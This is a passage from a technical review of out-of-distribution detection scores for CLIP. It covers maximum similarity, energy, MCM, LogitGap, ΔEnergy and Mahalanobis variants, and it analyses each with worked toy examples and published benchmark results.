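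In the four-image example, the maximum similarity is 0.30 for image B, 0.28 for A, 0.27 for C and 0.19 for D. The corresponding angles are 72.5, 73.7, 74.3 and 79.0 degrees. Both ID images correctly score above both OOD images. The near-tie between B's top two classes doesn't lower its score, because the score uses only the best class. Image D, which scored above B under MSP and almost the same as B under MCM, now scores lowest. But A scores only 0.01 higher than C, a difference of just over half a degree.

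### How maximum similarity fails

A high maximum can arise in two ways, because

s_max = s̄ + (s_max − s̄)

The first term is the average similarity, which reflects the image's level. The second is the centred maximum, or sharpness, which MCM measures. If all of image C's similarities rose by 0.02, its maximum would be 0.29, higher than image A's, even though its best class would stand out no more than before.

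Liang and colleagues measured the average logits of CLIP-B/16 with the ImageNet-1k class prompts, which makes it possible to see how often this is likely to matter. Divided by 100 to give similarities, they are:

| Images | Highest similarity | Average over the other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k (ID) | 0.308 | 0.173 | 0.135 |
| iNaturalist (OOD) | 0.265 | 0.179 | 0.086 |
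| SUN (OOD) | 0.267 | 0.179 | 0.088 |
| Textures (OOD) | 0.287 | 0.189 | 0.098 |

As with ImageNet-100, ID images have a higher maximum similarity, and OOD images have slightly higher similarities to the other classes. Textures is the extreme case, where close-ups of surfaces are moderately similar to many prompts, as image C is. Their average maximum is only 0.02 below that of the ID images.

The other weakness is that the score depends on the length of the class list. Adding a class can raise an image's maximum similarity but never lower it. For an ID image this usually makes little difference, since the correct class is already on the list and tends to give the highest similarity. An OOD image has no correct class on the list, so its maximum comes from whichever prompt fits best, and a longer list makes a close accidental match more likely.

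To estimate roughly how large this effect is, suppose an unrelated image's similarities were independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.025. The highest would on average be 0.038 above the mean with ten classes, 0.063 with 100 and 0.081 with 1,000. Real similarities to related prompts rise and fall together rather than independently, so the growth should be slower. In the four-image example, adding one class could reverse a ranking. If a fifth prompt had a similarity of 0.285 with image C and 0.20 with image A, maximum similarity would rank C above A. The centred maximum would still put A well ahead, at 0.068 against 0.024. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* reports the same tendency on subsets of ImageNet, where maximum similarity gets worse relative to MCM as the number of classes grows.

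### Energy at a high temperature

The energy score on prompts applies the usual formula to the similarities:

E_τ(x) = τ · log Σ_c exp(s_c / τ)

On CLIP, the usual temperature of 1 and CLIP's own temperature of 0.01 give two scores that have little in common.

To see what happens at a high temperature, write each similarity as s_c = s̄ + d_c, where the deviations d_c add up to zero. The average can then come out of the sum:

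E_τ(x) = s̄ + τ · log Σ_c exp(d_c / τ)

When the deviations are small compared with τ, exp(u) is close to 1 + u + u²/2. The first-order terms cancel because the deviations sum to zero, which leaves

E_τ(x) ≈ τ · log K + s̄ + V / (2τ)

where V is the variance of the image's K similarities. At τ = 1 this is log K plus the average similarity plus half the variance. The first term is the same for every image. The last is tiny: if the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.03, half the variance is 0.00045. Energy at τ = 1 is therefore, for practical purposes, the average similarity. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* gives this expansion and reports that energy closely matched the average in its experiments.

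An average over all the prompts is an odd choice for detection, since nearly all of them are unrelated to the image. The derivative of the energy score with respect to each similarity equals that class's softmax probability at the same temperature. With 1,000 classes and τ = 1, every class has a probability of about 0.001. Raising an ID image's similarity to its correct class by 0.1 therefore raises its energy score by only about 0.0001, a tenth of the increase a photograph gets from being 0.001 more similar to every prompt.

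The averages measured by Liang and colleagues suggest that energy at τ = 1 would be misleading on ImageNet-1k, since it would on average score the OOD images higher than the ID images. The average similarity, including the top class, is 0.173 for ID images, 0.179 for iNaturalist and SUN, and 0.189 for Textures.

### Energy at a low temperature

At a low temperature it is better to take out the maximum instead of the average:

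E_τ(x) = s_max + τ · log Σ_c exp(−(s_max − s_c) / τ)

The sum is the denominator of the softmax score from the previous section, so the formula can also be written

E_τ(x) = s_max + τ · log(1 / S_τ(x))

Energy is thus the maximum similarity plus a term that grows as the softmax score falls. This term is close to zero when no other class has a similarity near the maximum, and reaches its largest value, τ · log K, when all classes tie. As τ falls towards zero, so does the term, and energy approaches the maximum similarity.

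| Image | Status | Maximum similarity | Energy, τ = 1 | Energy, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ID | 0.280 | 1.602 | 0.280 |
| B | ID | 0.300 | 1.636 | 0.305 |
| C | OOD | 0.270 | 1.641 | 0.273 |
| D | OOD | 0.190 | 1.527 | 0.190 |

At τ = 1, the OOD image C ranks first because it has the highest average similarity, 0.255. At τ = 0.01, the order is the same as for maximum similarity. The near-tie that made MSP rank image B last now raises its score by 0.005. This makes energy appealing for lists with look-alike classes, since a terrier that matches two breeds equally well is still a dog.

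OOD images also receive the bonus, and it can grow with the number of classes. At τ = 0.01, its upper limit is 0.023 with ten classes, 0.046 with 100 and 0.069 with 1,000. An image for which 900 classes trail the best one by 0.05 gets a bonus of 0.020. This equals the average gap in maximum similarity between ID images and the lower-scoring Textures images, and is about half the gap between ID images and iNaturalist. Flat similarities are more typical of OOD images than of ID images, so with a long and varied class list the bonus tends to cancel part of the separation that maximum similarity provides.

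Results from Liang and colleagues fit this account. They used two small subsets of ImageNet with related classes, one of ten classes and one of 20, and treated each in turn as ID and the other as OOD. FPR95 was 8.7% for energy and 8.4% for maximum similarity with the ten-class list, and 20.8% and 20.2% with the 20-class list. The two scores were further apart with ImageNet-100, at 52.5% and 46.7%, but that test used different OOD images, so the class list may not account for the whole change. The similar results on the short lists also indicate that they computed energy on CLIP's scaled logits, the τ = 0.01 version.

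### Why energy behaves differently on a trained classifier

Energy's advantage over MSP on networks trained with cross-entropy is less dependable than the CIFAR-10 results of Liu and colleagues suggest. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues found an average FPR95 of 48.3% with energy and 37.2% with MSP, although energy had a slightly higher AUROC. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k, FPR95 was 50.5% with energy and 49.1% with MSP.

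Energy and MaxLogit do seem to differ very little across trained networks. Their FPR95 was 48.25% and 48.23% on the first network, and 50.5% and 50.1% on the second. They are so close because the highest logit contributes nearly all of the energy sum. For CIFAR-10 images, the first network's highest logit averaged 9.0 and the other nine averaged −0.1. At T = 1, a logit that is 9.1 higher than another contributes about 9,000 times as much to the sum.

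CLIP's unscaled similarities lack this property. A typical ImageNet photograph has a similarity of 0.308 with its best class and 0.173 with the others. At τ = 1, the best class contributes only 1.14 times as much to the sum as each of the 999 others, which together outweigh it. A trained classifier's logits are unbounded, so they can have a much wider gap. Multiplying CLIP's similarities by 100 widens the gap from 0.135 to 13.5, and energy again follows the maximum, apart from the increase that comes with a long list of classes.

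The logits of the CIFAR-10 network suggest that cross-entropy training raises one logit per ID image rather than all of them together. Averaged over all ten classes, they were about 0.8 for CIFAR-10 images and 1.3 for photographs of house numbers. Energy at a temperature of 100 would therefore tend to rank the house numbers above the CIFAR-10 images, just as energy at τ = 1 misranks images on CLIP. Energy works on such a network because its temperature is low enough for the one raised logit to dominate the score.

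### The zero-shot comparison on Caltech-101

Ming and Li compared the scores on CLIP-B/16 without training it on the ID classes, which were the varied object classes of Caltech-101. The table gives FPR95.

| OOD images | Energy | Maximum similarity | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN | 53.8% | 32.0% | 14.8% |
| Places | 50.5% | 33.0% | 20.5% |
| Textures | 74.1% | 54.7% | 15.0% |
| iNaturalist | 56.0% | 32.1% | 10.8% |
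| Average | 58.61% | 37.96% | 15.28% |

Average AUROC was 88.4% for energy, 92.8% for maximum similarity and 97.1% for MCM, so the order does not depend on the measure. Ming and Li do not state the temperature for energy, so the energy figures could reflect either the average similarity or the maximum with its bonus.

The ordering makes sense in both cases, because the energy score increases with similarity to the other classes, maximum similarity ignores those classes, and MCM subtracts their average similarity. On a varied class list, an image that is close to many prompts is probably not a good example of any of them, so subtraction is the right choice. Textures again shows this most clearly. It is the worst of the four sets for maximum similarity by more than 20 points, but no harder than SUN for MCM.

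Maximum similarity outperforms MCM on narrow class lists. Its average FPR95 on Food-101 was 1.2%, less than half that of MCM, and its lead on Oxford-Pets was larger. On Stanford-Cars both scores were nearly perfect. A photograph of a pet is fairly close to every pet breed, while a photograph of a forest is far from all of them. Subtracting the average similarity, as MCM in effect does, removes the similarity that a pet photograph has to all breeds, which is what separates ID from OOD images here.

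Two methods from 2025, LogitGap and ΔEnergy, try to do better by changing how the other classes enter the score.

### LogitGap: subtracting only the closest rivals

LogitGap differs from the centred maximum in using only the N highest similarities. Sorted from highest to lowest as s_(1), s_(2) and so on, they give the score

LogitGap_N(x) = s_(1) − (1/(N − 1)) · Σ_{j=2..N} s_(j)

Liang and colleagues observed that the similarities of the lowest-ranked classes overlap heavily between ID and OOD images. The classes ranked just below the best match should be more useful for identifying an OOD image, because several of them will have similarities almost as high as the best match.

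The choice of N then matters. They look for the N that gives the largest difference between the average scores of ID and OOD images. Since the highest similarity doesn't depend on N, this comes down to maximising

(average of s_(2) to s_(N) over OOD images) − (the same average over ID images)

N is chosen using imitations of OOD images instead of real ones. Each imitation mixes the CLIP features of two ID images from different classes in proportions of 0.3 and 0.7, with random noise added when the class list is long. For ImageNet-1k, this gave N = 88. Real OOD images would have given values between 90 and 110, and using those values changed FPR95 by less than half a point. A simpler rule of thumb, taking 20% of the classes, needs no images and did almost as well.

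The criterion compares only averages, whereas FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring ID images, so the criterion might not have picked a good value. The ablation on ImageNet-100 suggests that it did. The figures below are FPR95 averaged over three OOD sets: NINCO, whose images people checked individually for ImageNet objects; ImageNet-O, made up of images that ImageNet classifiers confidently misclassify; and ImageNet-OOD, which was also checked by hand.

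| Rival classes subtracted | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% |
| 9 | 46.3% |
| 19 | 44.2% |
| 39 | 44.4% |
| 59 | 45.8% |
| 79 | 48.2% |
| 99 (all) | 50.3% |

On the same three sets, MCM had an FPR95 of 49.9% and maximum similarity 46.7%. LogitGap with all 99 rivals does about as well as MCM, as expected if both measure the centred maximum. All of its advantage comes from leaving out the lowest-scoring rivals, and a wide range of cutoffs works. Using only the closest rival is by far the worst option, because any ID image with a look-alike class then gets a low score.

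The four-image example illustrates the same trade-off.

| Image | Status | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ID | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.087 |
| B | ID | 0.005 | 0.053 | 0.068 |
| C | OOD | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| D | OOD | 0.060 | 0.065 | 0.067 |

For image B, the average must include the distant classes to offset the one that nearly ties with the top class. Four classes are too few to have a noisy tail, so the example shows the drawback of a small N but not the benefit.

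Image D scores highly at every N because LogitGap, like softmax, does not change when all similarities rise or fall by the same amount. Liang and colleagues present LogitGap as a way to keep information about absolute size that softmax discards, and illustrate this with two sets of logits: (0.5596, −0.9808, −0.9808) and (0.9783, −0.6311, −0.4976). Both sets have a top softmax probability of 0.70. But LogitGap barely distinguishes them either, with scores of 1.540 and 1.543. MaxLogit would distinguish them, because the second set has a much higher maximum.

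They also offer a theorem to explain why OOD images have higher logits for the classes they are not assigned to. It assumes that there are two classes and that the features of OOD images lie between those of the two classes, plus some noise. An image halfway between two classes naturally resembles the second class more than an image from the middle of the first does, so the conclusion follows largely from the assumption. The theorem covers images like C, but not images like D, which are far from everything. The measured averages in the earlier table support the method better than the theorem does.

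A fair control for LogitGap would be a softmax over the same N classes. At a high temperature, it should rank images as LogitGap does, for the same reason that MCM matches the centred maximum. Liang and colleagues tested this control on sound recordings using CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP. FPR95 was 26.4% with MCM, 27.9% with the restricted softmax and 17.5% with LogitGap. They take this as evidence that LogitGap's advantage goes beyond dropping the tail. More likely, the softmax temperature was low compared with the differences between the logits, so the experiment changed the effective temperature as well as the formula.

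Even so, the method does seem to help on CLIP in practice. On the small ImageNet subsets with related classes, choosing N from imitation OOD data lowered FPR95 from MCM's 6.4% to 3.0% with the ten-class list, and from 22.6% to 14.2% with the 20-class list. Both results are also better than maximum similarity's. Replacing the plain gaps with their squares, square roots or exponentials changed the average on ImageNet-1k by less than one point, so the exact formula seems to matter much less than which classes go into it.

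### ΔEnergy: removing the best match

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *△Energy*, start by asking how much an image's energy would fall if its highest similarity were set to zero, as if CLIP had found no match with that class. The fall should be large for an ID image, because one class accounts for most of its energy, and small for an image whose other similarities are nearly as high.

Number the classes from the highest similarity down. With one class removed, the score is

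ΔE(x) = log Σ_j exp(s_j / τ) − log(1 + Σ_{j≥2} exp(s_j / τ))

where the 1 is exp(0), the contribution of the class whose similarity is now zero. The full method does this separately for each of the top c classes and averages the c results. In their zero-shot experiments, Zhu and colleagues set τ = 0.01 and c = 2.

At that temperature the formula simplifies in a way that the paper does not mention. Even a low similarity of 0.1 contributes exp(10), or about 22,000, to the sum, so the 1 is negligible. Without it,

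ΔE(x) ≈ −log(1 − p_1)

where p_1 is the highest softmax probability at τ = 0.01, which is MSP. This expression rises whenever MSP rises, so ΔEnergy with c = 1 ranks images exactly as MSP does. With c = 2 it becomes the average of −log(1 − p_1) and −log(1 − p_2), where p_2 is the second-highest probability. A method that sets out to improve the energy score thus ends up, at CLIP's temperature, as a softmax score with no information about level.

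| Image | Status | c = 1, τ = 0.01 | c = 2, τ = 0.01 | c = 1, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ID | 7.45 | 3.72 | 0.067 |
| B | ID | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.071 |
| C | OOD | 1.24 | 0.67 | 0.062 |
| D | OOD | 5.45 | 2.73 | 0.047 |

The first column of scores has the same order as MSP, with image B last. Going from c = 1 to c = 2 lifts B above C. The second term raises B's score because the two classes B resembles share nearly all of its probability, whereas C's remaining probability is spread over three classes. This is a sensible way to avoid penalising an image for resembling two similar classes. Image D still ranks far above B, as expected of a score that ignores level.

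At τ = 1 the 1 in the formula is no longer negligible, and the score behaves quite differently. It is then approximately

(exp(s_max) − 1) / (1 + Σ_{j≥2} exp(s_j))

and the order in the example is that of maximum similarity. For similarities like those measured on ImageNet-1k, this ranks images roughly by s_max − 0.27 · s̄. Maximum similarity subtracts none of the average and MCM subtracts all of it, so ΔEnergy at τ = 1 would be a compromise between the two.

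### Testing the equal-sums assumption

Zhu and colleagues prove that an ID image gets a higher ΔEnergy than an OOD image if its highest similarity is higher, assuming that the sum of the remaining terms, Σ_{j≥2} exp(s_j/τ), is about the same for both images. They consider this assumption reasonable because CLIP's similarities tend to be uniform.

Whether that is true depends on the temperature. In the four-image example at τ = 1, the remaining sums are 3.64, 3.79, 3.85 and 3.39, so the largest exceeds the smallest by less than 14%. At τ = 0.01, a difference of 0.01 in similarity multiplies a term by 2.7. The remaining sum for image C is then about 260 times that for A and 280,000 times that for D. B's sum is about 7,700 times A's, even though both images are ID.

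On real photographs the discrepancy is smaller but still large. The average similarity with the other ImageNet-1k classes is 0.006 higher for iNaturalist images than for ID images, and 0.016 higher for Textures. If the similarity with every other class rose by these amounts, the sums at τ = 0.01 would be about 1.8 and 5 times as large for the OOD images. The true ratios depend mostly on the other classes with the highest similarities, which cannot be determined from the averages.

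If the remaining sums were equal for all images, as the proof assumes, ΔEnergy, MCM and maximum similarity would each depend only on the highest similarity and increase with it, so all three would rank the images identically. The proof also shows that ΔEnergy makes the difference between an ID and an OOD score larger than MCM does, but this does not affect FPR95 or AUROC, which depend only on order. ΔEnergy can improve on maximum similarity only when the remaining sums differ, and it does so when they are larger for OOD images.

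A second theorem states that ΔEnergy has a false positive rate no higher than MCM's if the highest similarity is at most τ · ln 2. At τ = 0.01 that limit is 0.007, far below any similarity that CLIP normally produces, so the theorem does not apply to the setting in the experiments. At τ = 1 the limit is 0.69 and the condition always holds. But the proof shows that ΔEnergy is never larger than MCM for the same image, then applies the same numerical threshold to both. At a fixed threshold, a score that is lower for every image accepts fewer OOD images but also fewer ID images. When each score's threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, the theorem gives no reason to prefer either score.

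### What ΔEnergy achieved in experiments

For the main zero-shot test, Zhu and colleagues randomly split the ImageNet-1k classes into 40% ID and 60% OOD. They used a CLIP-B/16 model from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 76.7% | 76.9% |
| Maximum logit | 69.1% | 80.3% |
| MCM | 53.3% | 85.8% |
| MSP | 51.7% | 85.6% |
| ΔEnergy, c = 1 | 49.6% | 86.5% |
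| ΔEnergy, c = 2 | 46.4% | 87.1% |

The improvement over plain energy is 30 points, but any score that subtracts the competing classes' scores would achieve most of it. The gain over MSP is about five points. By the algebra above, ΔEnergy with c = 1 should have matched MSP at τ = 0.01 exactly, so the MSP baseline probably used a different set-up. The new part is the step from c = 1 to c = 2, which lowers FPR95 by three points and raises AUROC by less than one. The gain gradually disappeared at larger values of c, and FPR95 was back to 50.0% at c = 6. Because c = 2 was selected on this same test, its figure is a little optimistic.

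When the ID images also included drawings, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs of the ID classes, the advantage of c = 2 over c = 1 disappeared. FPR95 was 67.2% with c = 2 and 66.5% with c = 1, compared with 70.3% for MCM. ODIN had the lowest FPR95 of the four, at 61.3%, but not the highest AUROC.

ΔEnergy's result on dog breeds is hard to reconcile with the rest. With the 116 dog classes of ImageNet as ID and 166 non-animal classes as OOD, it had an FPR95 of 0.4%, compared with 0.5% for maximum logit and energy, 9.2% for MCM and 63.6% for MSP. On a list of look-alike breeds, one would expect scores that use level to be nearly perfect and softmax scores at τ = 0.01 to struggle. ΔEnergy performs like the first group, as it should at τ = 1. At the stated τ = 0.01, however, it depends only on softmax probabilities, and it is difficult to see how adding the second-highest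 one could remove almost all of MSP's errors. Either the temperature or the MSP baseline may have differed in this test, so anyone reimplementing ΔEnergy would do well to try both temperatures before relying on the published figures.

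## Mahalanobis distance and other scores on CLIP's image features

All the scores so far are computed from an image's similarities to the class prompts. The Mahalanobis score instead compares the image's features with those of labelled images from the ID classes, without using the prompts.

### Fitting the score and using it

Fitting takes four steps:

1. Run every labelled ID image through CLIP's image encoder and store its feature vector f(x).
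2. Average the vectors of each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from these differences, pooling all classes.
4. Invert Σ.

For a new image, the detector computes the squared distance to every class mean,

d_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

and uses minus the smallest of these distances as the score.

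Suppose the feature vectors have only two entries. Class 1 has four training images, at (−2, −0.5), (−2, 0.5), (2, −0.5) and (2, 0.5). Class 2 has the same pattern four units higher. The class means are then (0, 0) and (0, 4). Within each class, the first feature has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. Σ⁻¹ therefore multiplies squared differences by 0.25 in the first feature and by 4 in the second. Now take two new images, both closest to class 1:

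| Image | Status | Position | Squared Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | ID | (3, 0) | 9 | 2.25 |
| Q | OOD | (0, 1.5) | 2.25 | 9 |

Euclidean distance puts the OOD image, Q, closer to the class mean than the ID image, P. But ID images often lie two units to the side of their class mean and never as much as 1.5 units above or below it. Measured in standard deviations, P is 1.5 from the mean and Q is 3, so the Mahalanobis score ranks them correctly.

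The method needs labelled ID images, so it is not zero-shot in the ordinary sense. However, it can use those images to pick up regularities that the class names don't describe.

For a CLIP model of ordinary size, the Mahalanobis score seems to need less computation than critics often suggest. Ming and colleagues describe the inverse covariance as computationally demanding, and Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, consider the method inefficient at the scale of ImageNet. But with 1.28 million images and 768 features, the covariance takes about 750 billion multiplications and the inversion well under a hundredth of that, which a modern GPU can do in seconds. Extracting the features takes much longer, about 15 minutes at the speed that Adaloglou and colleagues measured for CLIP-B/16's image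 encoder, but every method that learns from the ID images needs that step.

### Text embeddings as class means

If text embeddings could replace the class means, the Mahalanobis score would no longer need labels. The comparison with image embeddings would have to use CLIP's shared space, because features from earlier layers of the image encoder have no counterpart in text. For vectors of length one, the squared Euclidean distance between an image embedding v and a prompt embedding t_c is 2 − 2(v · t_c), so without a covariance matrix the score would rank images exactly as maximum similarity does. Only the covariance matrix could change that ranking, and estimating it would still require ID images, though perhaps unlabelled ones.

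The larger obstacle is the modality gap. CLIP's training brings matching images and texts closer together than mismatched pairs in the batch, but image and text embeddings still occupy separate regions of the space. Even the embeddings of a photograph and its correct prompt are usually more than 70 degrees apart.

A Mahalanobis distance would magnify this gap. Add a third feature to the two-dimensional example, in which images lie close to 0 with a variance of 0.01 and all text embeddings lie at 1. An image at exactly 0 then has 100 added to its squared distance from every class. This would do no harm if the addition were the same for every image, but it is 81 for an image at 0.1 and 121 for an image at −0.1. The difference of 40 is much larger than the 6.75 that separates P from Q. Shifting all the text embeddings by the average difference between images and texts would remove much of the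 problem, but computing that shift also requires images.

The prompt-based scores are less affected. If all text embeddings share an offset g, an image embedding v has the same term, v · g, in its similarity to every prompt. MSP and MCM cancel this term, while maximum similarity and energy keep it.

Hu and colleagues define the gap more narrowly, as the part of a text embedding outside the space that the image embeddings span. If that part of a unit-length text embedding has length 0.6, the part inside the space has length 0.8, and by their theorem the squared distance between the text embedding and the best class vector is at least 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4. They propose learning the class vectors from the test images as they arrive, rather than rewording the prompts.

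The method learns a vector for each ID class and for each of 10,000 other labels, starting from their text embeddings. An earlier method, NegLabel, selected these other labels for being unlike the ID classes. For each test image, the method first computes the share of softmax probability that falls on the ID classes. If the share is at least 95%, it uses the image to update the ID class vectors. If the share is at most 5%, it updates the other 10,000 vectors. Otherwise, it changes nothing. Each update is one gradient step that brings the probabilities computed from the learned vectors closer to those that CLIP computes from the text embeddings. The final score is the share of probability on the ID classes, recomputed with the learned vectors.

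CLIP's probabilities use a temperature of 0.01, while the learned vectors use 0.05 during training. If the two temperatures were equal, the text embeddings would already reproduce CLIP's probabilities, and no vector would move. At the higher temperature, the text embeddings give probabilities that are too flat, so the updates pull each vector towards the images that CLIP assigns to its class and push it away from the others.

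On ImageNet-1k with CLIP-B/16, Hu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 12.8% for their method and 25.4% for NegLabel. On two sets of harder OOD images, the figures were 52.9% and 69.5%. The comparison is fairly clean because both methods use the same labels and starting vectors, but only the new method learns from the test images, including the OOD ones. AdaNeg, which also adapts to test images, reached 18.9% on the first benchmark when combined with NegLabel. Class vectors learned from images evidently work better than text embeddings, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from closing the modality gap and how much from seeing the OOD images.

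### A "zero-shot" Mahalanobis result

Hu and colleagues also list a Mahalanobis score among the zero-shot, training-free methods for ImageNet-1k, with an average AUROC of 61.5% and an FPR95 of 98.9%. They cite Lee and colleagues for the method, whose formula requires labelled images. In describing their experiments, Hu and colleagues do not say which images, if any, they used to compute the class means and covariance, or whether they replaced the means with text embeddings.

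The figures are odd because this detector does worse than chance by FPR95, where random scoring would give 95%, but better than chance by AUROC. That can happen if at least 5% of the ID images score below almost all the OOD images. Very long or very short feature vectors could cause this, as could a mismatch between text means and an image covariance. Without knowing what the score was fitted to, it would be unwise to treat this row as evidence about the Mahalanobis score on CLIP or to compare it with the results below.

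### Mahalanobis against MCM in 2022

Ming and colleagues' comparison of Mahalanobis and MCM is better documented. They used the same CLIP-B/16 image encoder for both scores and computed Mahalanobis on features from its penultimate layer. On ImageNet-1k, Mahalanobis averaged 73.1% AUROC over the four usual OOD sets, while MCM averaged 90.8%.

They also tested three harder pairs of datasets. ImageNet-10 has ten ImageNet classes chosen to resemble those of CIFAR-10, such as sports car, Siamese cat and Swiss mountain dog. ImageNet-20 has 20 related classes, including timber wolf, zebra and moped. Waterbirds combines photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds, and its OOD images show the same kinds of background without a bird. The table gives FPR95.

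| ID classes | OOD images | Mahalanobis | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 78.3% | 5.0% |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 43.0% | 12.9% |
| Waterbirds | Backgrounds without birds | 2.2% | 5.9% |

The two-dimensional example helps explain the Waterbirds result. Backgrounds vary a lot among the ID images, so differences in background add little to the distance. Every ID image contains a bird, so features that respond to birds should vary much less, and Σ⁻¹ magnifies any departure from their usual values. The ID images are also composites, so the Mahalanobis score may also be detecting traces of editing that a prompt would never describe.

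The Mahalanobis score does much worse on ImageNet-10, more so by FPR95 than by AUROC. Its AUROC was 85.6%, compared with 98.7% for MCM. The difference between the FPR95 and AUROC results again suggests that a minority of ID images have unusually large distances.

Ming and colleagues see the ImageNet-1k result as a sign that combined vision-language features are better than visual features alone. They also warn that the inverse covariance becomes inaccurate when images are scarce. Scarcity is unlikely to explain the result if they fitted the score to the full ImageNet-1k training set, which has over a thousand images per class. The comparison also tests only one way of using the visual features. It kept the feature vectors at their original lengths, and later work found that doing so seriously weakens the score on many models.

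### Mahalanobis++: removing the feature lengths

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) investigated why the Mahalanobis score is among the best on some ImageNet classifiers and poor on others that are equally accurate. The score implicitly assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance for all classes. They found that the lengths of the feature vectors often violate both assumptions.

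In a space with many dimensions, nearly all points drawn from a Gaussian distribution lie at about the same distance from the origin. For example, with 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the length of a vector averages 32 with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Müller and Hein prove more generally that the squared length concentrates around the trace of the covariance matrix Σ plus the squared length of the class mean. On SwinV2-B, a strong classifier with a weak Mahalanobis score, however, the lengths varied widely, both between classes and within them.

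The shared covariance is a poor fit when vector lengths differ between classes, because classes with longer vectors also tend to be more spread out. The shared matrix is therefore too narrow for them and too wide for classes with short vectors. Müller and Hein measured this mismatch as the squared relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, averaged over all directions. It was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.17 for a CLIP-B/16 model fine-tuned on ImageNet.

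Short vectors also lead to false acceptances. On SwinV2-B, Müller and Hein found that the detector accepted all the OOD vectors when they halved the vectors' lengths and rejected all of them when they doubled the lengths. It even accepted a vector of zeros. ID images are themselves far from their class means. Over the images used for fitting, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the correct class mean averages exactly the number of features, which is 1,024 for this model. A threshold that keeps most ID images must allow squared distances of about that size, and the origin may well be within that range of some class mean. The same problem explains why Mahalanobis detectors can miss plain black or single-colour images, which tend to produce weak activations and so short vectors.

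Mahalanobis++ changes the Mahalanobis score only by dividing every feature vector by its length, both when fitting the means and covariance and when scoring a new image. The variance mismatch fell from 0.26 to 0.12 on SwinV2-B and from 0.17 to 0.08 on the CLIP model, and the features came closer to a Gaussian distribution in the directions that Müller and Hein examined.

This conflicts with Ming and colleagues' reason for leaving the features unnormalised, which was that a Gaussian does not naturally fit points on a sphere. Their objection is correct for a distribution that covers the whole sphere. But if each class occupies only a small patch, the patch is nearly flat, and a Gaussian can describe it reasonably well.

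Normalising the feature vectors reduced average FPR95 on NINCO from 53.8% to 42.9% across 44 models with ImageNet-1k as ID. It improved the average result over five OOD sets for 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions were trained with a recipe that already produces feature vectors of similar length, which supports the explanation that normalisation helps by removing differences in length.

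Four of the models, three CLIP and one SigLIP, started from image-text pre-training. SigLIP is similar to CLIP but is trained with a different contrastive loss. The table gives FPR95 on NINCO. The relative Mahalanobis score in the last two columns subtracts a second distance, which the next part explains.

| Model | MSP | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Relative | Relative, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
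| CLIP-B/16 | 49.7% | 57.2% | 35.8% | 49.0% | 38.9% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 35.5% | 35.3% | 25.4% | 30.3% | 27.2% |
| CLIP-H/14 | 36.4% | 33.5% | 23.7% | 29.5% | 26.1% |
| SigLIP | 50.3% | 36.4% | 27.4% | 31.3% | 26.1% |

Normalisation helped most on CLIP-B/16, the smallest model. It also reduced this model's failures from 14 to 0 on 17 simple tests with synthetic images such as noise. The model fails a test if it accepts at least 10% of the images as in-distribution.

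However, all four models had been fine-tuned on labelled ImageNet-1k photographs, and the three CLIP models had first been trained on a larger set of ImageNet classes, so none of them is zero-shot CLIP. The results in the MSP column therefore come from a trained classification layer, not from prompts, and the features had already adapted to the ID classes.

Frozen CLIP may benefit similarly, because its pre-training divides each embedding by its length before computing the loss, so the loss does not directly penalize unequal lengths. Unequal lengths may therefore explain part of the poor result from 2022, but results from the fine-tuned models cannot show how large a part.

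### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The relative Mahalanobis score addresses a different weakness. It fits a second Gaussian to all the ID images together, ignoring their classes, with mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0. If d_0(x) is the squared Mahalanobis distance to this overall distribution, the score is

−min_c (d_c(x) − d_0(x))

An image scores highly if it fits one of the classes much better than it fits ID images in general.

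In the two-dimensional example, the overall mean is (0, 2). The variance of the first feature is still 4, but the variance of the second rises to 4.25 because it now includes the difference between the two classes. Suppose a third image, R, belongs to class 1 but lies far to the side because the photograph is unusually dark.

| Image | Status | Position | Mahalanobis score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
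| P | ID | (3, 0) | −2.25 | 0.94 |
| R | ID | (8, 0) | −16 | 0.94 |
| Q | OOD | (0, 1.5) | −9 | −8.94 |

The ordinary score ranks R below the OOD image, but the relative score ranks R and P equally. The first feature cancels out of the relative score because it contributes the same amount to both distances.

The same happens with more features. The overall covariance is the within-class covariance plus the covariance of the class means. In suitable coordinates, any direction in which the class means do not differ has the same mean and variance under both Gaussians, so its contribution cancels. With K classes, at most K − 1 directions remain. Like MCM, which subtracts the average similarity across prompts, the relative score discards what the classes have in common. It also has the same drawback, since an OOD image at (100, 0) that looks nothing like any ID image would get the same relative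 score as P.

### Nearest-neighbour cosine

A simpler alternative dispenses with means, covariances and labels. The nearest-neighbour score is the highest cosine similarity between the new image and any stored ID image:

S_NN(x) = max_i cos(f(x), f(x_i))

The nearest-neighbour score resembles maximum similarity, with ID photographs in place of prompts. Comparing images with images avoids the modality gap, and using the cosine removes the effect of feature length. The score doesn't depend on an assumed class shape, so it can handle a class that contains several quite different kinds of picture. But it needs the stored features of all the ID images, and a single mislabelled or irrelevant image among them can cause similar OOD images to be accepted as ID.

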